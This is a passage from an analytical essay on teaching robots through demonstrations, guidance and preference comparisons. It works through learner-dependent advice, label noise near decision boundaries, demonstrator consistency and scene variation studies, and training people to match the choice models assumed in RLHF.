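Guidance requires the least from the robot, which needs no display and no way to ask questions, but more from the designer, who has to know how the learner generalises and explain the consequences in words. It can also fail to address a problem that the designer didn't foresee, such as a robot that starts with a strong preference for the nearest bin.

Feedback can reveal that kind of problem, but the teacher has to interpret it and then think of a useful example. In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, Losey reviews five years of his group's work at Virginia Tech and reports that their experiments mostly favour giving teachers feedback. In their theoretical analysis, the group found exceptions when there is little to gain and when people struggle to understand the feedback. Both seem to apply to Huang and colleagues' results, the first to the unbiased learner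 and the second to the eight students who misread the robot's gaze.

One of the Virginia Tech designs tries to make the signal easier to notice. Air pouches around the robot's arm inflate under the teacher's hands when the robot is uncertain. The robot measures its uncertainty by training several versions of its policy and checking whether they agree. The teacher can feel where to give more demonstrations. But several versions trained on the same examples could agree on the wrong action, and the pouches would stay flat. Huang and colleagues' feedback would expose the error because it shows the robot's guess.

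Questions from the learner save the teacher from finding the next example, but they take away some of the teacher's control. Cakmak and Thomaz report from an earlier experiment that people often found a constant stream of questions annoying and had a poorer sense of what the robot had learned. People preferred to decide when the robot could ask. The button gives them that choice, but the learner still decides what to ask about, and with a real robot the teacher may not have the object it asks about.

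## Does the advice hold for other kinds of learner?

Designers write guidance for one kind of learner, so advice that works well for one robot may be bad for another.

### Close together or far apart

Suppose a robot has to learn from its owner which objects it can grasp and how fast to move as it approaches one. It learns graspability as a threshold and speed as a straight-line function of distance. For each task, the owner gives two examples a distance $\Delta$ apart.

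The threshold learner puts its boundary $\hat b$ midway between a positive and a negative example, so it can't be further than $\Delta/2$ from the true boundary $b$. The regression learner draws a line through its two points. If the owner's actions have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$|\hat b - b| \le \frac{\Delta}{2}, \qquad \text{sd}(\hat\theta - \theta) = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta}$$

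where $\theta$ is the true slope and $\hat\theta$ the learned one. Moving the examples ten times closer together makes the first learner's largest possible error ten times smaller and the second learner's typical error ten times larger.

An owner who uses the regression advice for grasping would show the learner the first and last of the 999 objects in the row. The learner would put its boundary near object 500 instead of between 637 and 638, and misjudge about 137 objects. The opposite mistake sent the rail robot to position 36 instead of 23.

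The best advice can also change with the learner, even when the task stays the same. A perceptron keeps a provisional boundary and adjusts it whenever it gets an example wrong. Zhu and colleagues report in their overview of machine teaching that learners of this type have much better guarantees on convergence speed if they see examples far from the boundary first. Most of the people who taught graspability without guidance began at one end of the row, which might have suited a perceptron quite well, but they had no way to tell from the outside which kind of learner they were teaching.

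Sometimes the teacher can work around not knowing the learner's details. Zhu and colleagues point out that a teacher who doesn't know the $\lambda$ in ridge regression can't teach a slope exactly with any finite set of examples. But from one correct example at $x$, the learner gets

$$\hat\theta = \theta\,\frac{x^2}{x^2 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the robot learns only half the slope from an example at $x = 1$, but 99 per cent of it from one at $x = 10$. A teacher can also test the robot and, if it falls short, simply exaggerate the next demonstration. If the robot moves half as far as it should after the example at $x = 1$, a second demonstration there with twice the correct movement fixes the slope exactly.

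### Wrong labels near the boundary

The borderline heuristic that Cakmak and Thomaz use assumes that the teacher labels every example correctly, but people are most likely to mislabel those closest to the boundary.

Suppose the possible cases lie evenly between 0 and 1, with the true boundary at 0.5, and the robot uses a nearest-neighbour classifier. The teacher shows one example on each side, at equal distances from the boundary. Each example determines the label for half the line, so one wrong label makes the robot wrong about half of all cases. Suppose also that the teacher misjudges each example's position by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05.

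| Gap between the two examples | Chance that each label is wrong | Largest error if both labels are right but the pair is off-centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 10% |

The middle column also shows the average share of cases the robot would get wrong, because each example determines how the robot classifies half the line. A teacher this uncertain should therefore choose examples well away from the boundary, even though a wider gap between examples makes the boundary's position less precise.

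Adding clear examples limits the damage from a mislabelled borderline example. Suppose the teacher shows 0.1, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.9. A wrong label at 0.49 makes the robot misclassify 20.5 per cent of cases. A wrong label at 0.1 would affect 29.5 per cent, because more of the line is closest to that example. A mislabelled borderline example is therefore not always the most damaging for a nearest-neighbour learner, but it causes most of the expected harm because people rarely mislabel something as clear as the example at 0.1.

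The borderline mistake is harder to catch with a threshold learner. If the teacher labels 0.1 as positive and 0.49 as negative, no threshold fits, and the program can report a contradiction. If the teacher labels 0.49 as positive, a threshold between 0.1 and 0.49 fits all four examples, so the program can't detect the mistake. The face learner has the same weakness. A teacher who shows an angry face with the wrong brows and calls it "angry" teaches the robot that brows don't matter. If the other three examples are correct, the robot will classify every face with certainty and get about a quarter of them wrong.

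A designer can protect against single mistakes by having the learner use the majority label among the three nearest examples. With three borderline examples on each side, spaced 0.02 apart, a single wrong label makes the learner misclassify at most 2 per cent of cases. But this takes six examples instead of two, and the optimal pair for a threshold would be too few for this learner to take a vote.

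### Demonstrators who agree with one another

Many robots now learn movements with neural networks. Nobody can work out the optimal teaching set for such a network, so designers have to rely on what tends to help or hurt its learning in practice.

One problem is that people do the same task in different ways. To pick up a nut, one person moves the robot's arm across the table and then down, and another moves it down and then across. Both work, but a network that minimises the squared difference between its actions and the demonstrated ones may learn a diagonal path that nobody demonstrated. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) tried a network designed to represent several options separately, but it generally did worse than their simpler networks.

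They then tried to make the demonstrators more consistent. They started with a robot policy $\pi$ trained on one skilled person's demonstrations and gave each action $a$ by a new person in state $s$ a compatibility score:

$$M = \begin{cases} 1 - \min\left(\dfrac{(\pi(s) - a)^2}{\lambda},\ 1\right) & \text{if novelty}(s) < \eta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy consists of five networks, and novelty measures how much their predictions differ. In a familiar state, the score falls as the person's action gets further from the predicted one, and reaches zero when the squared difference is $\lambda$. In an unfamiliar state, any action receives the maximum score.

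Guided participants first watched five examples of the skilled person's style. As they demonstrated, an indicator turned green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If too many actions scored zero, the system rejected the demonstration, replayed its three worst parts, and showed how the skilled person had handled a similar situation. Unguided participants only practised the controls before demonstrating.

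| Task | Original policy | Unguided data added | Unguided data, filtered afterwards | Guided data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on a peg (simulated, 16 people) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in a drawer (simulated, 4 people) | 24.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Egg onto a plate (real robot, 4 people) | 60% | 30% | – | 85% |

The figures are the robot's average success rates. Gandhi and colleagues report no significance tests, but a t-test on their results for each person in the nut task gives a p-value of about .03 for guided against unguided data. The guided data improved on the original policy by only 2.4 points, which chance could easily explain, so on this task guidance mainly kept new people's data from making the robot worse.

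The other two tasks had only four people each, and everyone demonstrated without guidance first, so practice may account for part of the gain. The change in people's movements on the egg task is better evidence that the guidance worked. The skilled person tilted the pan forward, while some unguided people tilted it sideways, which took less time. With guidance, people's demonstrations became longer and closer in length to the skilled person's, whereas practice would normally make them shorter.

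Filtering the unguided data after collection had almost no effect in these studies. It worked better on larger existing datasets, adding about 6 points on average in a square-nut task with 50 demonstrations from each person. This makes sense because discarding examples does more harm when there are few to begin with. The loss of data also complicates the comparison with guidance, since guided people replaced their rejected demonstrations until they had the full number, while filtering left the unguided group with fewer. A study could separate the benefit of the advice from the benefit of more usable data by adding a group that had to replace rejected demonstrations without being told what was wrong.

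Guidance also didn't help on average when people took over only when the robot was stuck. Gandhi and colleagues report that it produced better policies for three of the four people who tried this. But the fourth person's result was so much worse that the average success rate was the same with and without guidance, about 26 per cent.

All of this treats the first person's way of doing the task as correct. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that if cereal goes in the bowl before milk in the original demonstrations, the system will steer everyone towards that order. Steering everyone towards one way of doing a task is reasonable in a factory but less so in someone's kitchen.

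### Change the scene, keep the movement

The advice to be consistent seems to conflict with the advice to vary everything that doesn't matter. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the value of variety when teaching a robot arm to put a fork in a container. They varied five things: the type of fork, the fork's position, the container, the table's height and the table's surface. With four options for each, covering every combination would require demonstrations in 1,024 scenes.

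The researchers used only 16 scenes, with ten demonstrations in each, and compared two ways of choosing the scenes. The "L" plan changes one thing from the original scene, then restores it before changing another. The "Stair" plan also changes one thing at a time but leaves earlier changes in place. A third dataset had 160 demonstrations in one unchanged scene.

In tests with new combinations of two changes, the robot trained on the L data succeeded in 59 of 90 trials, compared with 22 for the robot trained on the unchanged scene. In two new kitchens, the robot trained on the Stair data succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, the one trained on the L data in 24, and the one trained on the unchanged scene in one. Varied training data clearly helped, but the difference between Stair and L could easily be chance.

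These robots had also trained on BridgeData V2, a large collection of earlier robot demonstrations. Without it, L succeeded in 28 of the 90 trials, and Stair failed all 40 in the new kitchens. Without the earlier data, variety could even be a disadvantage. When Gao and colleagues added unfamiliar objects to the original kitchen, the robots trained on varied scenes succeeded in nine of 15 trials, while the robot trained on the unchanged scene nearly always succeeded. With the earlier data, all three robots succeeded in every trial. The right advice therefore depends on the data the network has already trained on as well as on the algorithm.

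The same habit can be a mistake with one learner and useful with another. Leaving earlier changes in place wasted examples of "angry face", but Stair, which also leaves them in place, did best in the new kitchens. With Stair, the teacher also doesn't need to remember the original scene.

The researchers designed these plans themselves, so the results show which data help the robot, but not whether an ordinary person told to "change one thing and leave it changed" would collect equally good data.

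Variety and consistency mostly don't conflict because they apply to different things. Gao and colleagues varied the scene, while Gandhi and colleagues wanted people to act alike in the same situation. The compatibility score penalises unusual actions only in familiar states. In the egg task, the plate moved between demonstrations but the skilled person always tilted the pan the same way. Someone could do both by changing the scene often and using the same technique each time.

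This becomes harder when a change requires a different movement. A tall, narrow cup needs a different placing motion from a plate, and a higher table needs a different grasp. Gao and colleagues' robot also had the most trouble combining changes of this kind. It succeeded in eight of nine trials with a new fork on a new surface, but only two of nine with a new fork position and a new table height. A person who took "be consistent" too literally might keep using a movement that no longer suits the scene. For changes like these, the robot probably needs demonstrations of the combinations themselves.

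Demonstrations that seem consistent to a person may also be inconsistent in the robot's input. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), novices controlled a robot hand remotely while seeing one of three images of it on screen. The researchers then trained the same type of policy on two kinds of input. The novice demonstrations collected with one of the images gave the lowest success rate of the three when the policy received a point cloud of the scene, and the highest when it received key points on the hand and object. The study changed what people saw and gave them no advice about what to demonstrate, but it shows that the ranking of human teachers can depend on the learner's input.

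### Training people to judge as the algorithm assumes

Some systems learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two examples of behaviour and picks the better one, and the algorithm infers what rewards would explain the choices. This inference depends on an assumption about how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit that assumption.

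They used a game in which a van loses a point for each ordinary move, gains one for a coin and gets 50 for reaching its destination. People compared short pieces of two routes. The most common assumption, called partial return, is that people compare the points earned so far. For two pieces $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, it predicts

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the points earned in each. The alternative, regret, replaces the points with how far each piece falls short of the best possible play.

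Suppose one van makes three moves away from the destination and collects a coin on the last, while the other makes three moves towards it. The first has −2 points and the second −3, so partial return predicts that people will choose the first van 73 per cent of the time. But the first van ends up six moves further from the destination, so its best possible final score is five points lower. Regret predicts that people will choose it less than 1 per cent of the time. If someone chooses the second van, an algorithm that assumes partial return may wrongly infer that coins are bad.

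Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of influencing people. They displayed the relevant score beside each route, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the question. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret. The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended rule, with the control group's figure first.

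| Method | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Different question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the score worked for both rules but, like the ideal arrows, requires knowing the answer in advance. Training worked within the same game, and training on partial return carried over to a new game. Regret is harder to calculate, and people trained on it reported more trouble concentrating in the two-game study. The control group's choices also matched regret quite well already, which left less room for improvement.

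The p-values for training and for the different question are based on treating each choice as independent, although each person made about 50. In the training study, the researchers also removed and replaced nine of 19 people in both the control and partial-return groups, but only one of 11 in the regret group, mostly for failing checks of understanding or attention. Training in regret may have helped people understand the game, or the groups may have differed by chance. Either way, the results cover only people who passed the checks.

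Following the assumed rule didn't always produce a better reward function. People trained on partial return followed it well, but the algorithm still learned poorly from their choices, because most comparisons were between two pieces of a route with three moves each. Adding a constant to the reward for every move raises both totals equally, so these comparisons can't reveal the constant. The constant can greatly affect the van's behavior, since the van might drive around forever if the learned reward for every move were positive. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one route ended early.

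This training may change what people say they prefer without clarifying what they want. The concern is serious because the trained groups were finally asked which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest possible final score, not which path they preferred. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained on partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. Many were probably applying a rule they didn't fully agree with.

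Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they mean to change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. This is coherent, because if a person reports the points earned so far and the algorithm interprets the answer that way, it can recover the right rewards even when the person would have chosen the other route.

The experiments can't show that the training would leave people's own values unchanged, because the researchers taught everyone the rewards first. A person can add up points in the game without consulting their own preferences. Someone judging how a robot should behave around their children has no points to add up, and a rule about what to count could influence what they think matters.

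The training also tailors people's choices to one algorithm. Choices from people trained on partial return fitted the regret model worse than choices from people with no training. A company that later switched to an algorithm that assumes regret would have been better off with the untrained people's choices.
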